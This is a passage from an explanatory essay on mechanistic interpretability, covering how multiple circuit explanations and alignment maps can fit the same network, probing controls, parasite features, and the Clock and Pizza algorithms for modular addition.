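The totals probably overstate the disagreement, partly because "true" and "false" are only names. An OR gate at h1 becomes a NOR gate if low activations count as "true", and the interpretation of the final gate can be adjusted to compensate. This is like swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. Each hidden neuron that can be flipped this way doubles the number of interpretations, so a circuit with all six hidden neurons could have up to 2⁶ = 64 versions of the same explanation. If the count includes all such versions,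 an average of 535.8 could come from eight or nine different explanations per circuit.

Circuits can also differ in harmless ways. One may be the same as another except for an extra connection that doesn't affect the answers, or both may be correct because the network computes XOR along two routes at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits in language models that look different but carry out the same computation.

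It is harder to decide whether two explanations conflict when they use different gates. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the XOR experiments, gives an example with one hidden layer and weights chosen by hand. Of its three hidden neurons, h1 copies the first input, h2 copies the second, and h3 computes AND. The output is 1 if h1 + h2 − 2·h3 is greater than 1/2. Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, explain the network as follows:

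| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| One intermediate value | h1 − h3, "first input but not the second" | 1 − h3, "not both inputs" |
| Other intermediate value | h2 − h3, "second input but not the first" | h1 + h2 − h3, "at least one input" |
| Final gate | OR | AND |

Both explanations are correct on all four inputs, and this time interchange interventions don't distinguish them. For Alice, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Copying her value for "first input but not the second" makes both her values 1. Their sum is 2, which is above 1/2, so the network outputs 1, as an OR gate should. For Bob, take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying his value for "not both inputs" makes both his values 0, and the network outputs 0, as an AND gate should. Every other swap also produces the output that the explanation being tested predicts, as long as we change one intermediate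 value and hold the other fixed, so both explanations have an IIA of 100%.

Alice and Bob describe the same sum and the same cut-off at the output neuron. Alice's two values add up to h1 + h2 − 2·h3, and she compares the total with 1/2. Bob's two values always add up to exactly 1 more, and his cut-off is also 1 higher, at 3/2. No experiment on the output neuron could therefore prove one right and the other wrong. This arithmetic points to a more modest conclusion than that of *Paper Spotlight*, which concludes that the explanations are inconsistent with each other, because the output neuron is an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other, and that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective.

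They disagree about which intermediate values the network *uses*. If a later layer used Bob's "not both inputs" in a further computation, there would be a reason to prefer his description. But this network has no later layer, and both students describe it accurately. By contrast, the two interpretations of the earlier pair of neurons predicted different outputs under an intervention, and one prediction was wrong. Counting the explanations that pass a test doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, though Méloux and colleagues describe the explanations they found as incompatible.

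### Stricter tests

Some of the 85 perfect circuits may not explain the network, because a circuit run on its own can compute something the full network never does. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when x1 + x2 + c is greater than 1.5, where x1 and x2 are the network's inputs and c is the activation of another neuron, which is always 1. In the full network this neuron computes OR, because a single input of 1 raises the sum to 2. A circuit that leaves out c effectively sets it to 0, so the neuron needs both inputs to be 1 and computes AND. If the circuit still computes XOR correctly, it does so using an AND gate where the full network has an OR gate.

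A researcher can give the neurons outside a circuit activations from other inputs instead of deleting them. This choice also matters in large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations did.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter requirement. The circuit must stay close to the full network for every combination of values that the neurons outside it could have across a continuous range of inputs. In the example above, if c is 1 for every input in the range, the circuit has to work with c at 1, and its success with c at 0 is irrelevant. They also require a circuit to match the network throughout a region around each test input rather than at a few points. They used software that proves properties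 of neural networks to find circuits with these guarantees in image classifiers. Circuits that had passed only on sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes to the inputs.

Another option is to prefer the smallest circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that combines six components by XOR:

| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
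| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | 0 |

Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the whole network outputs x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also outputs x2. Removing any one of its components breaks it, but removing both v2 and v3 leaves {v1}, which still works. The circuit {v2, v4} is minimal in a stronger sense, because no part of it works alone, but it is twice the size of {v1}, the smallest circuit.

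A search that removes one component at a time can stop at {v1, v2, v3} and never find {v1}. Replacing v2 with v3, v4 with v5, or both gives three more circuits that are exactly as good as {v2, v4}. The smallest circuit need not be unique either. If we add two more components that each compute x2, they cancel each other out and the network's output stays the same, but three one-component circuits now tie for smallest.

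### Trying to choose a circuit

Later experiments compared the circuits that gave all four correct answers in a still smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Many of these circuits weren't simply larger versions of others, so removing unnecessary parts couldn't reduce them to a single circuit. The researchers at first compared circuits only by which neurons they kept, ignoring differences in connections, and two candidates stood out.

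Testing more inputs didn't distinguish the two circuits. With a little noise added to the inputs, both sometimes disagreed with the full network, and neither was clearly better. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), didn't distinguish them either. When the researchers trained the network without noise, the circuits differed more, but one handled noise better while another did better on distant inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise, which counts against them as explanations of that network.

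Interventions gave a little more information. When the researchers changed neurons inside the circuits and kept the new values within the normal range, one of the two leading circuits predicted the effects slightly better. More extreme values didn't help distinguish the circuits, because most of them passed. The neurons' activation function flattens out at high and low values, which probably hid the differences. When the researchers made extreme changes to neurons outside the circuits, every circuit failed.

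The most useful test treated each circuit as a single component and everything else as its surroundings. A good circuit should depend little on its surroundings, and the surroundings shouldn't be able to produce the answer without it. To check this, the researchers swapped either the circuit or its surroundings between runs on different inputs and looked at whether the original answer stayed the same. Several candidates got perfect scores when the circuit was swapped, but when the surroundings were swapped, the circuit that had done slightly better under interventions scored highest.

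The researchers then returned to the connections they had set aside. The winning set of neurons had several versions that differed in their connections but all got the same scores. That may not matter to someone who wants to know which neurons to monitor. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, though understanding might. But the gate a neuron computes depends on its connections, so the tests had identified a set of neurons without identifying an algorithm.

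## Matching any algorithm to any network

The XOR experiments searched a limited set of mappings between networks and algorithms. For larger networks, researchers find the mapping by gradient descent and must decide how complicated it may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions a network that does a task matches *every* algorithm for that task. A perfect match would then reveal nothing about how the network works.

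### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which treats the network and the algorithm as two systems of variables, any of which a researcher can overwrite to see what changes. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, under some translation between their states, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

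The right translation isn't always obvious, as a small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows. A network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, with a sum of 1.88, so the network computes AND. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them with an AND gate.

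Suppose h1 represents the first variable. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm gets its first input from the source, so it has two 1s and outputs 1. But copying the source's h1 into the network's run on the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs 0. The outputs agree for the other 15 swaps of h1, but an exact match requires all 16 to agree.

The problem is that the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both. Rotating back gives y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2, which equals x1, and y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2, which equals x2. If we copy y1 instead of h1 and then convert back to the original neurons, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs 1, and all the other swaps match too.

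### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can work out the rotation by hand in a large network. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it in four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm will get.
2. Apply an *alignment map*, at first an arbitrary rotation, to the layer's activations for a base input and a source input.
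3. Copy one variable's coordinates from the source to the base, undo the map, and run the rest of the network.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and use gradient descent to adjust the map so that the network's output moves towards the algorithm's.

The network's own weights never change, and the loss has no term for whether the network normally uses the coordinates that the search finds.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a *hierarchical equality* task. The network receives two pairs of items and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. For example, two circles and two squares count as alike, and so do a circle with a square and a star with a cross. The search found a map with an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

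They also got 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But closer analysis showed that the coordinates for this variable split into a representation of each word, so the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The coordinates in the equality network did not split this way, so the two perfect scores supported different conclusions.

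### The theorem

A rotation can only turn the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a simple map. Sutter and colleagues allowed any map that can run backwards, and made five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never give the same activations.
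3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network does the task correctly on every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that also does the task has some map that gives an IIA of 100%. The algorithm must give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, because the map can't relabel the outputs, but its intermediate steps can be anything.

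The second assumption is less demanding than it looks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved something similar for language models with random starting weights, and so did Sutter and colleagues. The third fails if a model has tokens that never score highest, like "film" in the toy vocabulary for soft prompts, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. For example, an odd algorithm for AND first computes D, which is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 1 if x1 is 1 and D is 0. This computes AND correctly, but the AND network just adds two numbers and compares the total with 1.8.

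The map gives each of the four ordinary activations a code with two parts, one for D and one for everything else. Each part is different for every input, so either part alone identifies the input and therefore determines D. An interchange joins the first part of one code to the second part of another. There are 16 such combinations, and 12 of them never arise from an ordinary input. We are free to choose which activation the map turns each of these 12 into, so we look up the algorithm's answer for that combination and choose an unused activation that makes the network give the same answer.

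For example, take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The algorithm keeps x1 = 1 from the base and gets D = 0 from the source, so it outputs 1. We send this combination to, say, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, where the sum is 2. The network then outputs 1, matching the algorithm, although x2 was 0 in both inputs. We do the same for all 12 combinations. The first assumption ensures that unused activations never run out, since a list of inputs can't use up a continuous range. The resulting match is perfect because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the map.

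No linear map can do this in the AND network. With (1, 1) as the base, taking D from (1, 0) or from (0, 1) must push the sum below 1.8, while taking D from (0, 0) must keep it above 1.8. But under a linear map, the change from (0, 0) equals the other two changes added together, so it would lower the sum more than either one does. A match can fail when the map is restricted, so a successful match is evidence again.

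### Matching networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice. For the non-linear maps, they used small neural networks that can run in reverse.

On hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones for the algorithms that check equality. Researchers would normally take this as evidence about where the network handles the equalities. With a non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, which removed that evidence. The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

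The other main task was choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, which Makelov and colleagues had also given GPT-2 Small. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues matched it to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Before training, when none of these models could do the task, non-linear maps gave a perfect IIA at every size. The maps also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

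These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task. An untrained network can still preserve information about its input, and changing its activations still changes its output. A powerful map can therefore compute the right answer from the activations and then change them so that the network outputs that answer, which means the computation happens in the map.

Simpler maps were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match throughout, even before training, while non-linear maps with one or two layers gave a perfect match only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of a task. Sutter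 and colleagues have an intuition that the linear results are the ones to trust, but say they can't justify it formally.

### The earlier dispute over probes

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem with *probes*, which are classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe might score well because the activations encode parts of speech, or because they only identify the word and the probe has memorised that word's usual part of speech.

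To check, they made a *control task* that gave each word a random tag, the same one everywhere the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
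| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large neural network probe can learn almost any assignment of tags, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang remarked that if a representation loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The 2025 theorem extends much the same point from reading activations to controlling them.

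Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that control tasks are too unlike real language. A control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, though the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best possible model for the task does nothing but memorise each word's tag.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring *description length* instead. This is roughly the number of bits needed to send someone the labels if they already have the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Sending 1,000 yes/no labels directly would take 1,000 bits. A simple probe might take 50 bits to describe and another 100 to correct its mistakes, for a total of 150. A complicated probe that takes 800 bits to describe and makes no mistakes would be more accurate but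 score much worse. Voita and Titov report that description length requires less tuning of the probe than selectivity does.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends them as a baseline for probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly. Early activations helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls.

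According to Sutter and colleagues, the probing literature never settled how complex a probe should be. Researchers turned to interventions partly because a probe shows what a classifier can extract but not what the network uses. But an alignment map is also a trained model, so researchers still have to decide how complex it may be.

### Maps that fail on new inputs

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. A lookup table for one set of inputs has no entries for others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear map's IIA on the test sentences was low. On the hierarchical equality task, they tried an algorithm that copies the first of the four items before doing anything else. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the item's identity seemed to be present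 in the activations. They suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough.

This reply helps only if researchers test the maps on inputs that differ enough from the training examples. The maps that matched untrained networks did well on held-out examples, so the usual held-out test would not have ruled them out. New names are a better test, because an algorithm that depends on the order of the names should work with any names.

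Generalisation is also central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that a network *implements* an algorithm whenever some map, however complicated, makes interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network, because such a map lets a researcher control the network, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

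One example is a circuit for hierarchical equality, a task where the answer is yes if both pairs of items match or neither does. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four items. It never separately checks the second pair, but the result of that check follows from the two values it does compute. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. Many people would hesitate to say that this algorithm explains the circuit's success.

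Geiger, Harding and Icard judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour in new cases. If a child does the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. A map tailored to shapes and faces supports no such prediction. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

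They also describe the maps in the theorem as strikingly difficult to find in practice. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but they understate the results on choosing names, where gradient descent found near-perfect maps even for untrained models.

### Does a stone compute?

Philosophers were debating unrestricted mappings long before anyone applied them to neural networks. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. For example, a stone might warm from 10.1 to 10.2 to 10.3 degrees while a program passes through states A, B and A. If we label the three temperatures A, B and A, the stone has gone through the program's states.

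The usual answer is that the program would have gone from A to C if it had received a different input, and nothing about the stone reflects this. David Chalmers therefore required the parts of a system to correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because that answer doesn't refute it. The swaps are real interventions on the network, and its outputs change as the algorithm predicts. But the theorem is narrower in scope. It requires a network that already does the task and loses no information about its input, so it doesn't apply to stones.

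### Why linear maps need support too

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does on the grounds that a match through a non-linear map shows less. This restriction relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of activation space. If a network encodes a concept in some other way, a linear search can miss it and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the network doesn't use it.

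Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from successful searches with linear maps, in tasks from arithmetic to syntax. These results show that linear encodings are common, but searching only for linear encodings can't rule out nonlinear ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a counterexample in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. A vector's direction stores which symbol appeared, and its size stores the symbol's position. Suppose the sizes for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then adds up to 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. Changing the third symbol to B would change these to 1 and 0.11. No direction stores only the third symbol, because the same two directions also store the first and second.

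The evidence from large language models is less clear. Models have been found to place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and Sutter and colleagues count these encodings as non-linear. But a circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out, so the encodings are still linear on a looser version of the hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

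Even if the hypothesis is true, a linear map can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd algorithm on Pythia-1b, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Neither English nor the model works this way. Yet they found maps, only slightly more flexible than rotations, that let them strongly shift the model between "is" and "are" by swapping the subject's gender.

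In a toy version, g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and n controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n starts at −1, and g has no effect on the verb. We can describe the activation by g and n − g instead of g and n, which is a linear change of coordinates. For a masculine subject, n − g is 0. If we copy g = 1 from a sentence with a feminine subject and hold n − g at 0, then n must rise to 1, and the verb becomes plural. This change of coordinates has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

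This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, but here the steering direction needn't be dormant, because the model uses it for ordinary singular and plural subjects. Checking for inactive pathways might therefore not reveal the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that linear maps of this kind exist whenever the two directions separate the relevant cases clearly enough, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

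The gender algorithm is harmless because no researcher would believe it. Their other main example is more worrying because it is plausible that Llama 3.1 8B stores a "carry the one" variable when it adds 27 and 64. Using the learned map to copy this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, changes the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

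Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, and the model might store a carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly. But the researchers also found that maps of the same kind could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

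## Networks trained separately on the same task

Alignment maps compare one network with one proposed algorithm. Other studies train many networks on the same task and check whether they learn the same algorithm. Much of this work uses *modular addition*, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Experiments usually use a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 10 comes after 9.

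A modulus of 59 gives only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can try them all. If two networks answer every question correctly, the researcher can't tell from the answers whether they work the same way, but might be able to tell from their weights and activations.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how small transformers do modular addition. These networks first memorise their training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, begin to answer new questions correctly, which researchers call *grokking*. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) distinguishes a circuit that memorises from one that generalises. Both give the right answers on the training examples, so telling them apart requires testing them on new questions.

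The generalising circuit, as Nanda and colleagues describe it, turns addition into rotation:

1. Place each number t on a circle at the angle w·t. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding of t then contains cos(wt) and sin(wt).
2. Multiply these values for the two inputs, a and b, to find the position of their sum. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
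3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The networks do this at several frequencies and add up the scores. Nanda and colleagues checked the account by examining the weights and activations and by removing parts of the computation at particular frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which summarises the work, reports that the generalising components appeared before the sudden improvement on new questions, so progress was visible inside the networks before it was visible in their answers.

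### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the *Clock* and described a second, the *Pizza*. The paper compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B used standard learned attention. In Model A, attention gave every token the same weight, so the network had no easy way to multiply its inputs.

The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two positions instead of multiplying. The average lies inside the circle, at

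cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second part points at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets the distance from the centre and, if it is negative, moves the point to the opposite side. To get the answer, the network has to double the angle, which also cancels any move to the opposite side. Ordinary ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for each answer c is then about

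|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b.

For example, both algorithms can compute 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1). The Clock computes a cosine of 0.5·0 − (−0.87)·1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5, which gives a point at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza averages the two points and gets (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15 degrees and only 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

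| Sum | Clock: correct answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because opposite numbers average to the centre, which has no direction. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and using several frequencies helps with pairs that are nearly opposite. For example, with a modulus of 59, numbers 29 apart have a factor of only 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost 1 at frequency 2.

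### Measurements that tell them apart

In the Pizza algorithm, only the average of the two embeddings matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the output, whereas in the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how similar the gradients for the two inputs were. They also measured *distance irrelevance*, which is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. Distance irrelevance is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as in the Pizza.

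| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When Model A's embeddings were reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain values of a − b. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

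The two models gave the same answers but different scores, so a user who could see the probabilities would have had a clue that they worked differently. The gradients and the single-circle tests require access to the network itself.

The evidence that Model B was a Clock was less complete. With one circle, Model B's score for the correct answer varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network's last step was imprecise.

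Among networks that blended constant and learned attention, those with little learned attention looked like Pizzas and those with more looked like Clocks. Wider networks needed more learned attention to look like Clocks. However, neither algorithm describes most of the networks, even on this simple task. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clear circles, as did about 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers.

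### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must be 2, 7 or 12. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it must be 7.

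Neurons can narrow down the possible answers even when the modulus is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. With a modulus of 7, a neuron that computes cos(2π·2t/7) is positive when t is 0, 3 or 4. A neuron with frequency 1 instead of 2 is positive for 0, 1 and 6. Only 0 is in both groups, and neurons with shifted waves can pick out other answers in the same way.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer more than 10% ahead of every other answer. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, whether or not the networks used attention.

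This is compatible with the finding of two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that the Clock and the Pizza could be very different implementations. At a high enough level of description, any two accurate networks are the same, since both add modulo 59. The abstract algorithm is more informative because it predicts the number of frequencies, but unlike the Pizza formula, it doesn't predict which sums a network will be least confident about.

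A general description can also help predict behaviour on new inputs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. If the model keeps using this circuit, it should be able to handle unfamiliar sums in any of these forms.

In a follow-up, the same group went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the constant and learned attention of the original study. In both attention designs, a typical first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b:

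cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

When the shifts φ and φ′ are equal, the neuron depends only on the average of the two positions, as in the Pizza, whereas a Clock would need waves in a + b. The shifts were usually close to equal with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Among its first-layer neurons at one frequency, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the filled disc of a Pizza rather than the thin circle of a Clock.

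But their own results show that the two designs differ. With learned attention, a few first-layer neurons did respond to a + b, so attention did some multiplication. The difference in where neurons were most active was small but statistically significant. The gradient test still separated the designs on average, by a margin they call "very strong" in their appendix, although some networks overlapped.

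Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that a network can score like a Clock on the older measurements if its frequencies complement each other well, or if its neurons' two shifts differ. Complementary frequencies can't explain why Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b when it had only one circle. Perhaps the small amount of multiplication matters more than we would expect from the number of neurons doing it.

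The Clock and the Pizza imply different gradients and scores, which researchers could test, so they were never equally good explanations of the same network. The remaining dispute is over networks with learned attention. These seem to do mostly averaging with some multiplication, and neither original formula describes that mix exactly.

### Differences that come from the seed or the analysis

Some differences between trained networks are harmless. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 23, where each neuron settles on a single frequency. They prove, for a simplified version of training, that the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. A new seed may therefore give a neuron a different frequency, but the 512 neurons together still cover all 11 possible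 frequencies, and their errors cancel out.

Other differences come from the method of analysis. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found waves of every frequency in trained networks, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers got this result because they used a Fourier transform suited to addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. To multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³), one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to be adding exponents.

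### What identical probabilities determine

The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers but with different probabilities. Two networks that also give the same probabilities must have much more similar internal representations, at least in the last layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this for models that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). GPT-2 and many image classifiers have this form, where f(x) is the activation just before the last linear layer.

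Suppose two such models use vectors of the same length and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If their output vectors are varied enough, a single invertible matrix A relates their representations f and f′, so that f′(x) = A·f(x) for every input x.

An example with two-number vectors and three outputs shows why. The first model's output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the second model's are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). In each model, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is the dot product of f(x) and the difference between their vectors. Since the ratios are the same in both models, comparing the first output with the third gives f1 = f1′ + f2′, and comparing the second with the third gives f2 = f2′. So f1′ = f1 − f2 and f2′ = f2 for every input.

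With only two outputs, there would be one equation for two unknowns. The theorem therefore requires a model whose vectors have M numbers to have at least M + 1 outputs, and the outputs' vectors must differ in M independent directions. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers.

The matrix A is the same kind of freedom as inserting Q and its inverse into the two-weight network, but the theorem shows that the last layer has no other freedom. So if a flat boundary separates English texts from other texts in one model's representation, one also separates them in the other's. But claims about single coordinates, lengths or angles may be true of one model and false of the other.

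The theorem does not cover earlier layers, so two networks could still compute matching final representations by different algorithms. Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that the models' last layers were more alike than the earlier layers tested.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirements for variety and for vectors of the same length. Suppose f(x) has a third number that every output vector multiplies by zero. This number could be any function of the input without affecting the probabilities, so two models could differ there in a way that no matrix can undo. The paper shows that a linear map still relates the parts of the representations that affect the probabilities.

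They conclude that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities or in none. For example, each text can be followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If a flat boundary in one model's representations separates the texts for which "yes" is the most likely next token from those for which "no" is, then all equivalent models have such a boundary. Patterns that involve the unused part of the representation may not carry over to equivalent models.

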